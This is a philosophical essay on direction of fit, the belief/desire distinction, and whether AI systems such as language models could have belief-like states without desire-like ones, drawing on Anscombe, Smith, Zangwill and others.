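# Direction of fit and whether an AI system could have beliefs but no desires

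## What has to be decided, and the terms needed

In the philosophy of mind, a state's direction of fit is the way it is meant to match the world. A belief is meant to change to fit the facts, while a desire is meant to get the facts changed to fit it. A household thermostat has a simple version of this distinction. It holds two numbers, a reading of 18 degrees and a set point of 21. Both are temperatures for the same room in the same units, and someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which was which. They differ in how the thermostat uses them. When the room warms or cools, the sensor overwrites the reading. The set point changes only when someone turns the dial, and the thermostat keeps the boiler running as long as the reading is below it.

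A state's *content* is what it represents. The reading has the content that the room is at 18 degrees, and the set point has the content that the room is at 21. These contents are propositions, which can be true or false. Believing a proposition and wanting it to be true are both examples of what philosophers call "propositional attitudes". Once the room reaches 21 degrees, the reading and the set point have the same content, but one is still a reading and the other is still a set point, so they must differ in something other than content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples where it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes something or has it as a goal, such as that a war has broken out, or that banks often refuse loans to members of some group.

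The two numbers differ in *functional role*, which is what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes. The room's temperature causes the reading, while someone turning the dial causes the set point. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is right, being made of silicon doesn't prevent a system from having desires. Someone who thinks a desire must involve feeling as well as the right role will reject functionalism.

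Direction of fit adds to the role a norm about what should change when an attitude doesn't match the world. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) sets out the usual account. Beliefs have mind-to-world fit, which means that a belief that doesn't match the world should change, and it would be inappropriate to change the world to suit the belief. Desires have world-to-mind fit, which means that the world should change to match the desire, and it would be wrong to give up the desire merely because it is frustrated. Lauria and Deonna call direction of fit a metaphor, and philosophers still dispute what it means literally.

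The "should" is hard to explain. Suppose a thermostat's sensor sticks, and the reading stays at 18 while the room warms to 25. The number is still a reading, even though it is now wrong. So we can't determine a state's direction of fit only from what it does. We also need an account of what it is supposed to do. For a thermostat, we can get this from the manufacturer's drawings. A neural network has no such drawings. Training sets its billions of internal numbers, and nobody labels any of them as a reading or a set point.

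A *belief-like state* has mind-to-world fit, meaning that it is supposed to match how things are. A *desire-like state* has world-to-mind fit, meaning that it is supposed to bring about what it represents. The term "desire-like" covers goals and intentions as well as cravings. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* records a similar technical usage, in which "desire" simply means a motivational state.

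Desire in the everyday sense may be something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) treats action-based theories as the most widely held. In their more careful form, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, or to learning from reward, and they would classify AI systems quite differently. If desire requires a disposition to pleasure, a system that feels nothing has no desires, even if it persistently pursues a target. A system that cannot move or feel could still have desires if desire consists in reward-based learning.

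A *purely representational system* is a system all of whose contentful states are belief-like. A simple example is a thermometer, which is what remains of a thermostat without its set point and switch. "Representational" is used here in a narrow sense, in which a state represents only if it is supposed to show how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) uses the word this way when it contrasts "representational" states with "motivational" ones, as it does in places. In the ordinary sense, desires are representational too, since a person who wants rain represents rain, and a thermostat's set point represents a temperature just as its reading does. A purely representational system can still produce output. A thermometer moves its needle, and a far more complicated system could produce pages of text without that output alone being evidence of a desire.

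### Moral judgment and motivation

Chat assistants readily produce sentences such as "stealing is wrong". If the system has no desires, how to interpret those sentences depends on some old disputes in ethics.

The Humean claim, named after David Hume, is that belief alone does not motivate. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law states it strictly, saying that whatever a person believes, only a separate desire will move her to act. On this view, a patient who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection will not be moved to take it unless she also wants something, such as to be cured. This is probably still the majority opinion, but Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and others hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself or can produce a desire that motivates.

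An *amoralist* is someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but has no motivation to act on them. Some philosophers think a sincere moral judgment always brings at least a little motivation, and conclude that the amoralist is either insincere or not competent with moral words. Others think the link between judgment and motivation is contingent, so amoralists are possible. A purely representational system that wrote moral sentences would closely resemble an amoralist, provided that the Humean claim is true and that "sincere" can apply to such a system.

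*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which represent things as being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes it as the view that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. On this view, a lack of desires would not by itself stop a system from making moral judgments.

*Expressivism* is the view that moral sentences express desire-like attitudes, not beliefs about moral facts. Van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, explains that this view treats simple moral sentences as conventional devices for expressing attitudes for or against something. For instance, "Stealing is wrong" might express disapproval of stealing. It is then unclear what the sentence could express when it comes from a system that disapproves of nothing.

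*Hybrid views* hold that moral judgments or sentences involve both a belief and a desire-like attitude. Schroeder (2009), in *Hybrid Expressivism*, observes that textbooks begin by asking whether moral sentences express one or the other, and that the hybrid theorist replies "Why not both?" Ridge and Köhler (2015), in *Metaethical theories, hybrid*, point out that a moral judgment might be only a belief even though the sentence that reports it also expresses something desire-like. If so, a system with beliefs and no desires could still make moral judgments, but it would lack the desire-like attitude that its moral sentences express.

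### Three terms from machine learning

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, before any further training as an assistant. Given a stretch of text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training loss* is the number that training reduces. It measures how far the model's outputs are from the target, in this case the token that actually came next. *Reward* is the number that reinforcement learning uses to make some actions more likely and others less likely. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning after the prediction stage, so a chat assistant has usually had both kinds of training.

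Loss and reward are numbers used in the training procedure, and their use there doesn't show that the trained model wants to lower its loss or raise its reward. To want that, the model would need an internal state that represents loss or reward and has world-to-mind fit. Whether it has such a state is a separate question.

### The order of the decisions

Someone who has to judge a particular system faces four decisions, and it helps to take them in this order.

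1. Choose a criterion for direction of fit. The *mistake criterion* sorts a state by whether a mismatch with the world counts as an error in the state or in what somebody did, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a shopper and a detective. The *persistence criterion*, which comes from Michael Smith, sorts a state by whether it tends to vanish, or to endure and prompt action, when things appear otherwise. The *function criterion* sorts a state by what evolution, learning or training selected it to do. All three give the expected answer for the thermostat (if a manufacturer's design counts as selection), so the thermostat cannot help anyone choose among them.
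2. Check that the question makes sense. "Beliefs but no desires" may not describe a possible mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something, on his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition uses the other, and together they leave no obvious room for a believer who desires nothing.
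3. Apply the criterion to the system. A base model, a system trained by reward and a chat assistant differ in their histories and in what they do, so a verdict on one does not carry over to the others.
4. Read the system's moral sentences by a theory of moral language. If cognitivism is true, the verdict on desires makes little difference to what the sentences express. It makes a large difference if expressivism or a hybrid view is true.

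People tend to start at the third step, by looking at what a system does and asking whether it seems to want anything. Two people who do this can agree about all of the system's behaviour and still disagree about its desires, because they are using different criteria without stating them. Skipping the second step is also risky. If belief requires desire, a finding of "beliefs and no desires" indicates an earlier mistake, and the system has either both or neither.

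### Speaking of goals without settling whether there is a mind

None of these steps includes deciding whether AI systems have minds, which is helpful because opinion is divided. *AI Wellbeing* finds that almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that language agents, systems built around a language model, can have both. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and draw only tentative conclusions about whether they have beliefs and desires.

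Chalmers notes that people usually understand beliefs and desires as mental states, so saying that a system believes something implies that it has a mind. "Model" and "goal" imply less. To avoid the dispute, he proposes to speak of *generalized propositional attitudes*, which include states that play the explanatory role of beliefs and desires but do not require consciousness, free will or a mind. His example is also a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He allows that it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly has a representation and a goal. He treats whether an AI system has *genuine* beliefs and desires as a separate question, and suspects that disputes over it are at least partly verbal, because people use each word for several different notions. His later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes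 a similar approach with the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire".

Even in the looser vocabulary, an ascription of a goal can be wrong. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey at least some version of the principle that a system with a desire takes the actions it believes will fulfil the desire, because that principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. Ascribing a goal to a system serves no purpose if it does not help predict the system's actions. Having a goal in the generalized sense also does not settle whether a system has attitudes such as disapproval. A thermostat's set point is such a goal, but it does not follow that the thermostat disapproves of cold rooms. An expressivist who needs disapproval, and not just any state with world-to-mind fit, must therefore say what else disapproval requires.

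Empirical work can already proceed on these terms, at least for belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set aside whether language models really believe anything and tested whether attributing beliefs to them helps predict what they do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them), and social science experiments with results to forecast. For each case they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and some for a decision. From one set of answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ordered the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

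This is good evidence for something belief-like, in the generalized sense, but much weaker evidence of desire. In many of the tasks, the instructions specified a decision threshold, the odds of a bet or how bad different errors would be, so the model could answer coherently without having any preference of its own about the outcome.

The methods for looking inside models have had a similar bias. In probing, for example, researchers train a simple classifier to read a fact off a network's internal activity, such as whether a board game has a black piece on a given square. They can do this because they know independently where the pieces are. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals, since researchers seldom have independent information about what a system's goals are. If such methods found many belief-like states and no desire-like ones, that would be only weak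 evidence that the system had no desires.

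## First criterion: whether a mismatch is an error in the state or in the action

The mistake criterion goes back to a story in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both do their jobs, the two lists will match. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man comes home with margarine. The detective has made a mistake in the record and should correct the word. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and correcting his list would not put it right. Anscombe remarks that if his wife pointed out the margarine, he would hardly reply "What a mistake! We must put that right" and write "margarine" on the list.

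Anscombe adds the condition that the mismatch must be the only thing wrong. If the wife wrote "butter" when she meant to write "margarine", the shopper's list also contains an error, but one about what she wanted, not about what he bought.

Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes the passage in full and argues that later philosophers misread it. Anscombe compares a record with an intention or an order. The list expresses the man's intention if he wrote it himself, and has the role of an order if his wife gave it to him. Frost thinks it matters that she does not mention desires, because people constantly fail to fulfil their desires without making any mistake. His example is someone with an unwelcome desire to murder out of curiosity. If this person never murders anyone, he has not blundered in the way an actor with stage fright has. Not murdering anyone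 could be a mistake only once he intends to do it.

Lloyd Humberstone holds that all mistakes in performance come down to false beliefs. On this view, the shopper's error might be a false belief that the tub in his hand contains butter. Anscombe disagrees, and describes someone who says to herself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. As Frost points out, her thumb may have slipped. She could know where both buttons are and still fail to do what she said she was doing. If such cases are possible, errors in action are a separate kind of error, as the criterion requires.

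### How the story became a claim about belief and desire

John Searle did most to bring direction of fit into recent philosophy of mind. In 1983 he described it as a matter of responsibility for fitting. If a belief is false, the belief is at fault, and the believer can put things right by changing it. If a desire is unfulfilled, giving it up does not put things right, so the fault lies, "so to speak", with the world. Searle treats the notion as primitive and does not explain what this responsibility consists in.

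He illustrates it with an example that Kissine (2007) quotes in *Direction of Fit*. When Cinderella shops for shoes, she takes her foot size as given and looks for shoes to fit it, while the prince, looking for Cinderella, takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Kissine finds this hard to apply to the future. Someone who believes it will rain tomorrow expects the future to fit the belief, and someone who wants rain is also looking for a future that fits. Asking about mistakes separates the two better than asking what each takes as given. If tomorrow is dry, the believer was wrong and the person who wanted rain was only unlucky. But nobody's action was at fault either, so for a desire about the weather, the criterion rules out an error in the state but doesn't place one anywhere else.

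Mark Platts gave the other much-quoted version in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He calls falsity a decisive failing in a belief, but about desire he writes only that "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". He writes "crudely" because the statement is literally false. There is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit a would-be murderer, and he does not obviously have a decisive reason to change it himself. Law observes that people are comfortable saying that a belief ought to fit the world, but want to know what a desire is for before they say that the world ought to fit it. Platts himself had doubts about the distinction because he suspected that all desires include some element of belief. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, point out that he did not endorse the view that others quote from him.

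### Humberstone's two intentions

Humberstone (1992) wanted to say where the "should" comes from, and he looked for the answer in the mind of the person who has the belief or desire. On his account, she also has intentions about her own beliefs and desires, and those intentions set the standard. He gives a formula for each direction of fit:

- Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

*B* stands for believing, *W* for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". A believer intends not to believe *p*, given that *p* is false, and someone with a desire intends *p* to be true, given that she wants it. Suppose *p* is "the shop is open". If a woman believes *p* when the shop is shut, she has failed to do something she intended, so the error is in her belief. If she wants the shop to be open and it is shut, what she intended has also not happened, but the failure is in how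 things are.

The formula for desire fails when people disown their desires. A man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette badly and have no intention of smoking one. By the formula, his craving does not have world-to-mind fit, yet cravings are among the most obvious examples of desires. Humberstone accepts that "intend" is too strong a word for such cases but doesn't supply a better one, and Frost mockingly calls the missing attitude a "humberstention". Replacing "intend" with "desire" or "value" won't work for the belief formula because, as Humberstone argues, a false belief is still mistaken even if holding it would be wonderful for oneself or for everyone.

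Humberstone acknowledges that his account is also circular. Both formulas explain direction of fit in terms of intention, which itself has world-to-mind fit, so anyone who didn't already understand world-to-mind fit would learn little from them. The belief formula also makes an intention part of having any belief, which matters for whether a mind could lack desire-like states. Frost suggests that Humberstone could avoid the circularity by replacing "Intend" with "Standard", so that there is simply a standard against believing *p* when *p* is false. But this change also removes Humberstone's explanation of where the standard comes from.

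### Rational requirements and reasons

Nick Zangwill avoids the question of whether the world should fit a desire by looking at how mental states relate to one another. In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* (2009), he distinguishes "vertical" relations between a mind and the world, such as truth, from "horizontal" relations between the states of one mind. He takes horizontal rational requirements to be essential to what a belief or a desire is. If someone seems to see a dagger in front of her, it is rational for her to believe that there is one. If she wants a dagger, it is rational for her to intend to get one. If she only imagines a dagger, it would be irrational to believe on that basis that there is one. In an earlier version, which Sobel and Copp quote, a state counts as a belief that *p* only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make it rational, and as a desire that *p*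 only if it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring *p* about.

A person can be under a requirement without obeying it. A mother who ignores all evidence about her son's guilt still has a belief about it, because it is irrational for her to keep it. Zangwill's account therefore allows for a great deal of human irrationality, which an account of how beliefs usually behave might not.

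Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, returns to the relation between mind and world but replaces the crude "should" with reasons. Beliefs are states that people have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give people reason to change the world. Paar, in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's exact definition of desire and applies it to theories that define value by the attitudes that fit it. On this definition, a desire that *p* is a state that gives its owner a *subjective reason* to make *p* the case if it is not already. A subjective reason is, roughly, one that a person has from her own point of view, and it may be weak or rest on an error.

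This is a clear improvement on Platts. A shopper who wants butter and has none has some reason to buy it, though the price may be a better reason not to. The account also fits the man giving up smoking, who can have a reason to smoke without intending to, provided that his craving gives him one. Frost thinks it is too strong to claim that a state supplies reasons merely because it is a desire. For example, Gregory's account requires the would-be murderer's wish to give him a subjective reason to murder, however heavily other reasons outweigh it, which some readers will accept and others will find absurd. Frost also objects that anyone who already knows how reasons for action differ from reasons for belief does not need direction of fit to explain the difference.

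### Sobel and Copp's arguments against norms

Sobel and Copp's opening argument is that any normative account has to assume the distinction it is meant to explain. Suppose that, on such an account, a person ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true, but may properly desire *p* even if it isn't. A desire can also match the world, when things are as the person wants. Philosophers call a matching belief "true" and a matching desire "satisfied", and Sobel and Copp ask what distinguishes truth from satisfaction, other than that one applies to beliefs and the other to desires. Gregory maintains that his account escapes both of their arguments. His wording helps with this one because it distinguishes the two states by what a person has reason to change, without calling one "true" and the other "satisfied".

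Sobel and Copp ask what counts as a "perceptual experience" in an account that relates states to other states, as Zangwill's does. If the experience includes believing what one seems to see, the account is circular. If it is only an appearance, the person may know that it is misleading. In Law's example, someone has measured two lines and found them straight, though the curved background makes them look bent. She ought to go on believing that they are straight. Sobel and Copp raise the same dilemma against Smith's persistence criterion.

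Zangwill replies that his requirements hold only to some extent and can be outweighed by other considerations. On his view, even a person who knows that she is hallucinating a dagger has some reason to believe in it, though she should not believe in it all things considered. Similarly, the look of the lines would give some support to thinking them bent, but the ruler would give much more to thinking them straight. This answers the counterexample, but it doesn't give Sobel and Copp a way to identify a belief without already understanding perception, imagination and intention, since Zangwill defines each of these states by its rational relations to the others. That is tolerable for human beings, because everyone knows what perceptual experience is, but more awkward for an AI system, where someone would first have to decide which internal activity, if any, plays the role of perceptual experience.

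Sobel and Copp also argue that the norms for belief cannot make a state a belief, because the state is subject to those norms only because it is a belief. Something non-normative about the state must explain why the norms apply, they think, just as non-moral facts about certain killings explain why murder is wrong. Zangwill can accept part of this. He allows that physical states may realise rational norms, so there could be a non-normative fact underneath every norm. But the norm may still help make the state what it is. A carved piece of wood is a bishop in chess because the rules let it move diagonally, even though some facts about the players explain why those rules are in force. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who applies the criterion, as Sobel and Copp do, what makes a mismatch an error in a particular state.

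### One state under two kinds of norm

The Humean argument about motivation works only if no single state can have both directions of fit, which Law denies. He imagines offering someone a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If she manages it, she ought to drop the belief because the evidence is against it, but she also ought to keep it because she is paid to. These don't contradict each other, since the first "ought" is epistemic and the second is prudential. Law concludes that although epistemic norms typically govern beliefs while moral and prudential norms govern desires, both sets can govern a single state.

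The pixie case shows that a belief can be subject to two kinds of norm, but it isn't an example of a belief that is also a desire. Gregory's definition would require her to have a reason to bring pixies to the wall, and the money gives her only a reason to keep believing in them. A normative theorist can also reply, as Frost notes in discussing Humberstone, that the theory concerns only the sense in which every false belief is mistaken, whatever the believer gains by holding it.

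*Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends a more promising candidate for a state with both directions of fit. It argues that wanting to read a novel is believing that one has a reason to read it. That belief ought to fit the facts about one's reasons, and one's actions ought to fit the belief. The state has one direction of fit towards "I have a reason to read the novel" and the other towards "I read the novel", so it need not have both towards the same proposition. Whether or not desires are like this, the criterion can classify a single state as both belief-like and desire-like. Anyone who applies it to an AI system should therefore say which proposition the classification concerns, and shouldn't stop looking for a desire-like role after finding a belief-like one.

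### Frost's case against mirror images

Frost argues that no single relation runs one way for belief and the opposite way for desire, though talk of two directions suggests one. If there were such a relation, a belief would have the form Ought-to-Fit ⟨mind, world⟩ in Frost's notation, and a desire would have the form Ought-to-Fit ⟨world, mind⟩. Only the order would differ, which would explain why there are exactly two directions.

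He first looks for an "ought" that could apply on both sides. Moral norms fail because some desires are wicked, and norms of usefulness fail because false beliefs can be useful. That leaves a bare standard of correctness, like the standard for playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata. There is a correct way to play it whether or not anyone ought to play it, and a pianist may have good reason to play it wrongly to amuse her friends.

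Even this standard applies unevenly. Every belief is either correct or incorrect. But Anscombe also describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never buys any, so there is no purchase to be correct or incorrect, and Anscombe would not say he made a mistake in performance.

Beliefs and desire-like states also differ in content. People can believe almost any proposition, but an intention is naturally an intention *to do* something. If desire-like states are limited to contents about the person's own actions, they are no longer symmetrical with beliefs. Without that limit, a theory has to allow a desire-like state with the content that 2 + 2 = 4, which has no evident connection with action.

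Frost concludes that Anscombe was comparing a state, belief, with an event, someone's attempt to do something, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state. The standard for the belief is truth, and the standard for the attempt is success. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, also reject the mirror-image picture, but they argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities face constraints in both directions. They propose comparing knowledge and action as achievements instead, and they think it is ethically important not to regard action as essentially bending the world to one's mind.

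These arguments weaken the metaphor more than the test. The detective's error and the shopper's error still differ, whether or not they mirror each other. But without the symmetry, showing that a state is not belief-like does not show that it is desire-like, so each claim needs its own evidence. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, describes states that fall between the two. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument, or fantasises, that the office door is shut has made no mistake if it is open. Archer still classes both states with belief, because they support the same inferences. From "the office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Smith is away. That conclusion does not follow if we replace the first premise with the order "Shut the office door!" He concludes that the mistake test tracks what an attitude aims at, not its direction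 of fit. On either view, a false representation that nobody needs to correct is not evidence of a desire.

### Whose standard applies to an artifact

Frost imagines a man who can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit him. The complaint would make sense if a tailor had meant them to fit his present size, since the jeans would then be defective. Otherwise he is treating the jeans as though they could notice the problem and do something about it. When someone calls an artifact's state "mistaken", we can likewise ask where the standard comes from, and for an AI system there are usually several possible sources.

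In a hypothetical case, a model produces a shopping list for a household every Friday. A company trained it on records of past purchases, adjusting it whenever its list differed from what the household then bought. This week the list includes butter, but there is margarine in the fridge. The company meant the list as a diet for the household to follow, and used past purchases only because it had no better data. The household forwards each list to a shop, which is supposed to deliver whatever is on it.

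| Whose standard | What is at fault | Role of "butter" on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Training, which corrected the model to match purchases | The list | Belief-like, as in the detective's record |
| The designer, who meant the list as a diet | The household's choice of food | Desire-like, as in an instruction |
| The user, who sends the list as an order | The shop's delivery | Desire-like, as in the wife's list |

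The model, the list and the margarine are the same in every row, so two people who disagree about whether "butter" has mind-to-world fit may agree on all the facts about the model but rely on different authorities.

The desire-like verdicts in this table are not evidence that the model wants butter. The wife's list serves as an order, and her husband makes a mistake if he buys margarine, but the paper itself has no desires. Similarly, the user's standard is what places the error in the shop's delivery. The model itself would have a desire-like state only if it did something that could go wrong by a standard set by one of its own states.

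Suppose the model buys the groceries itself. Its plan lists butter, but it puts margarine in the online basket. If the plan sets the standard, the mistake is in what the model did, and the plan is plausibly a desire-like state. Frost adds that a demand makes sense only if its target can be sensitive to it and adjust. A system that checks the basket against the plan and swaps the margarine for butter meets at least a thin version of this condition. One that changes the plan to "margarine" does what Anscombe thought the husband would hardly do. Observing which correction the system makes is useful, but it doesn't settle which one it should have made, because a faulty system may correct the wrong thing.

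On Zangwill's and Gregory's accounts, the evaluator would not have to choose whether the designer, the user or training sets the standard, because the standard comes from rationality or from the reasons of whoever has the state. This works only if the system can be irrational or have reasons, which needs a separate argument in the case of an AI system.

An evaluator who cannot assume that the system has reasons must say where the standard for judging the error comes from. The designer's purposes are usually the easiest to discover, but they cover a product's outputs far better than the internal states of a neural network. Users' purposes can differ, so the verdict may vary from user to user. Training shaped the internal states, so it can provide a standard for them, but anyone who appeals to it must say what it shaped a given state to do, which is the subject of the function criterion.

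## Second criterion: whether a state survives contrary evidence

The persistence criterion concerns only what states tend to do, so using it doesn't require deciding whose standard a state should meet. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) defined a belief that *p* as a state that tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that not-*p*, and a desire that *p* as one that tends to endure despite that perception and disposes its owner to bring *p* about. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will usually stop believing it when they see an empty shelf, but someone who wants milk to be there will still want it and may go out to buy some.

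Smith repeated the definition in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) and warned that it was rough and simplified. Law explains that Smith avoided the word "should" because he planned to use belief and desire to analyze normative judgment, and the analysis would have been circular if he had defined them in terms of norms.

Frost separates three dispositions in the definition:

- (a) to vanish in the face of a perception that not-*p*
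- (b) to endure in the face of such a perception
- (c) to dispose the owner to act so as to bring *p* about

A belief has (a), and a desire has both (b) and (c).

The definition was part of an argument that nobody acts without a desire. Bromwich (2009) sets out the argument in steps in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*. In this argument, a "motivating reason" is the psychological state that explains an action.

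1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that every motivating reason includes a desire. Suppose a man gives blood because he believes that it is right. By this argument, his belief cannot be the whole explanation. He must also have a goal, and a state that does not survive contrary evidence cannot be a goal. The third step depends on the definition, because if a belief could also be a state that the world must fit, the man's belief might supply the goal by itself.

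Hopes and wishes also have world-to-mind fit, but many people would hesitate to call them desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith did not consider this a deep objection. He restated the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", Donald Davidson's term for desires, hopes, wishes and similar states. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) withdraws several of his earlier claims but still explains an action by a desire paired with a belief about the means to satisfy it.

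### Turning the definition into a test

In principle, someone could run the following test on a person or a machine:

1. Name the state, by saying which proposition *p* it represents, without yet deciding whether it is a belief or a desire.
2. Present evidence that *p* is false.
3. See whether the state goes.
4. See whether action to bring *p* about follows.

| | No action to bring *p* about | Action to bring *p* about |
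|---|---|---|
| **The state goes** | Belief-like | Either a belief-like state next to a separate desire that *p*, or a single state with both (a) and (c) |
| **The state stays** | No verdict | Desire-like |

An action is easy to attribute to the wrong state. Suppose a household system has the entry "there is milk in the fridge" in its records. When the camera shows an empty shelf, the system deletes the entry and then orders milk. The order will make the entry's content true again, but the entry didn't cause the order, because it had already been deleted. Something else must have caused it, such as a standing target for what the fridge should contain.

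Inaction can also mislead. A farmer who wants rain does nothing to bring it about, because she knows of nothing she could do. Before counting inaction as evidence against a desire, the tester has to give the system a way to bring *p* about and make sure the system knows of it.

### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Law imagines demonstrating the Müller-Lyer illusion to a class. He draws two parallel lines of equal length with a metre-stick, checks that they match, and then adds the lines at the ends that make one look longer. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes that they are equal. Sobel and Copp give the example of puddles that seem to lie on a hot, dry road. An experienced driver sees them and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

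In those cases the appearances are misleading, but beliefs can also survive good evidence against them. In another of Sobel and Copp's examples, Fred is sure that it will not rain. He sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure. Frost describes a belief in a friend's innocence that rests on a long history of trust. When the evidence looks bad, his first impulse is to look for reasons to doubt the evidence, not the friend. Law mentions psychiatric delusions, which can be even harder to shift.

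Sobel and Copp ask whether we must say that Fred merely wishes it would stay dry. Smith's definition does not strictly imply this, because it also requires a desire to dispose its owner to act, and Fred is not disposed to do anything to keep the rain away. His state belongs in the "no verdict" cell of the table, which is still a failure of the definition, since Fred obviously has a belief.

Jim's certainty that 2 + 2 = 4 raises a different problem for the test. No appearance will weaken his certainty, and it is hard to say what perceiving that 2 + 2 is not 4 would be like. The test stops at its second step, though Jim's state is as clear a belief as any.

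Some desires, however, disappear when the definition requires them to persist. Sue says that she supports the San Francisco 49ers, but she switches teams based on recent results and will stop wanting the 49ers to win if they start losing. One could say that she really wants to support whichever team is winning. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy that desire only by wanting a particular team to win, so for now she does want the 49ers to win.

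For certain problematic desires, Smith had also suggested looking at betting. If someone desires that *p*, they should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as the prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and nobody could award that as a prize. It also doesn't help with desires for things that people believe no one has the power to award.

Law takes a higher-stakes example from the economist Amartya Sen. Women in India typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, though they were no healthier by outside measures. Sen suggests that the women were content because they knew health care was less available to them, and Law concludes that their desire for good care had disappeared. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, since a woman may describe her health as good and still want a doctor. But people do stop wanting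 things they know they will not get, and philosophers call the result an "adaptive preference".

Frost's example is the desire that a car be red now. When he sees that it isn't red, he stops wanting this, because he can see that he cannot have it. He may immediately start wanting the car to be red very soon, but that is a different desire.

In the last two examples, the evidence shows both that *p* is false and that nothing can make it true. No one can make the car red at a moment when it is already blue. A state that disappears on such evidence may still be an ordinary goal, since sensible agents often give up goals they can't achieve. So the evidence in the second step of the test should show that *p* is false but leave the system able to make it true. Otherwise, a planner that drops an impossible task will seem to have had only a belief about it. This change does not resolve Sue's case,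 because her team could still win next week.

### What counts as a contrary perception

The word "tends" allows for exceptions, and Law asks how many. "Tends" cannot mean only that most beliefs vanish, because the definition is meant to explain what makes any given state a belief. It might mean that every belief is disposed to vanish, but that other conditions can prevent it from vanishing. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it sits undissolved in water already saturated with sugar. Similarly, the belief that the two lines are equal might be disposed to vanish but persist because of the measurement. Law replies that we have no reason to think this belief has such a disposition.

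His reply seems too quick. Undissolved sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in fresh water, and Law's belief about the lines can be tested in a similar way. If he learned that his metre-stick was faulty, the look of the lines would probably change his mind, whereas a wish that they were equal would survive. But this defence changes the criterion, because the belief now gives way to evidence that its owner accepts, and accepting evidence looks very much like having another belief.

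Sobel and Copp also put this dilemma to Zangwill, and each of Smith's two wordings faces one side of it. In 1987 Smith wrote of "a perception that not p". Saying that a driver perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so this definition is circular. In 1994 he wrote of "a perception with the content that not p", which the driver can have while taking it for a mirage. A perception she dismisses will not remove her belief that the road is dry, so this definition gives the wrong answer about both the road and the lines.

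They consider two intermediate options. Perhaps the perception must count as evidence for its owner. But to treat something as evidence that the road is wet is to believe that it counts in favour of thinking so, so the criterion again relies on the notion of belief it was meant to explain. Or perhaps the new state can be any state with the content not-*p*. A belief that *p* would give way if the new state were a contrary belief. A desire that *p* would survive a contrary belief, and often even a contrary desire, because people live with conflicting desires. This might work if there were only beliefs and desires. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it, even though the intention was not a belief. A settled contentment with never having seen Paris also tends to drive out the desire to see it.

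How much the circularity matters depends on what the criterion is for. It did not trouble Humberstone, because he did not think Smith was offering an analysis of the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp think Smith was, since he presents his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. The circularity matters less to someone who only wants to classify the states of a particular robot. If she has other grounds for treating the camera's reading as belief-like, she can use changes in that reading as the contrary evidence when she tests the robot's other states. But she cannot use the same test to establish that the camera's reading is belief-like.

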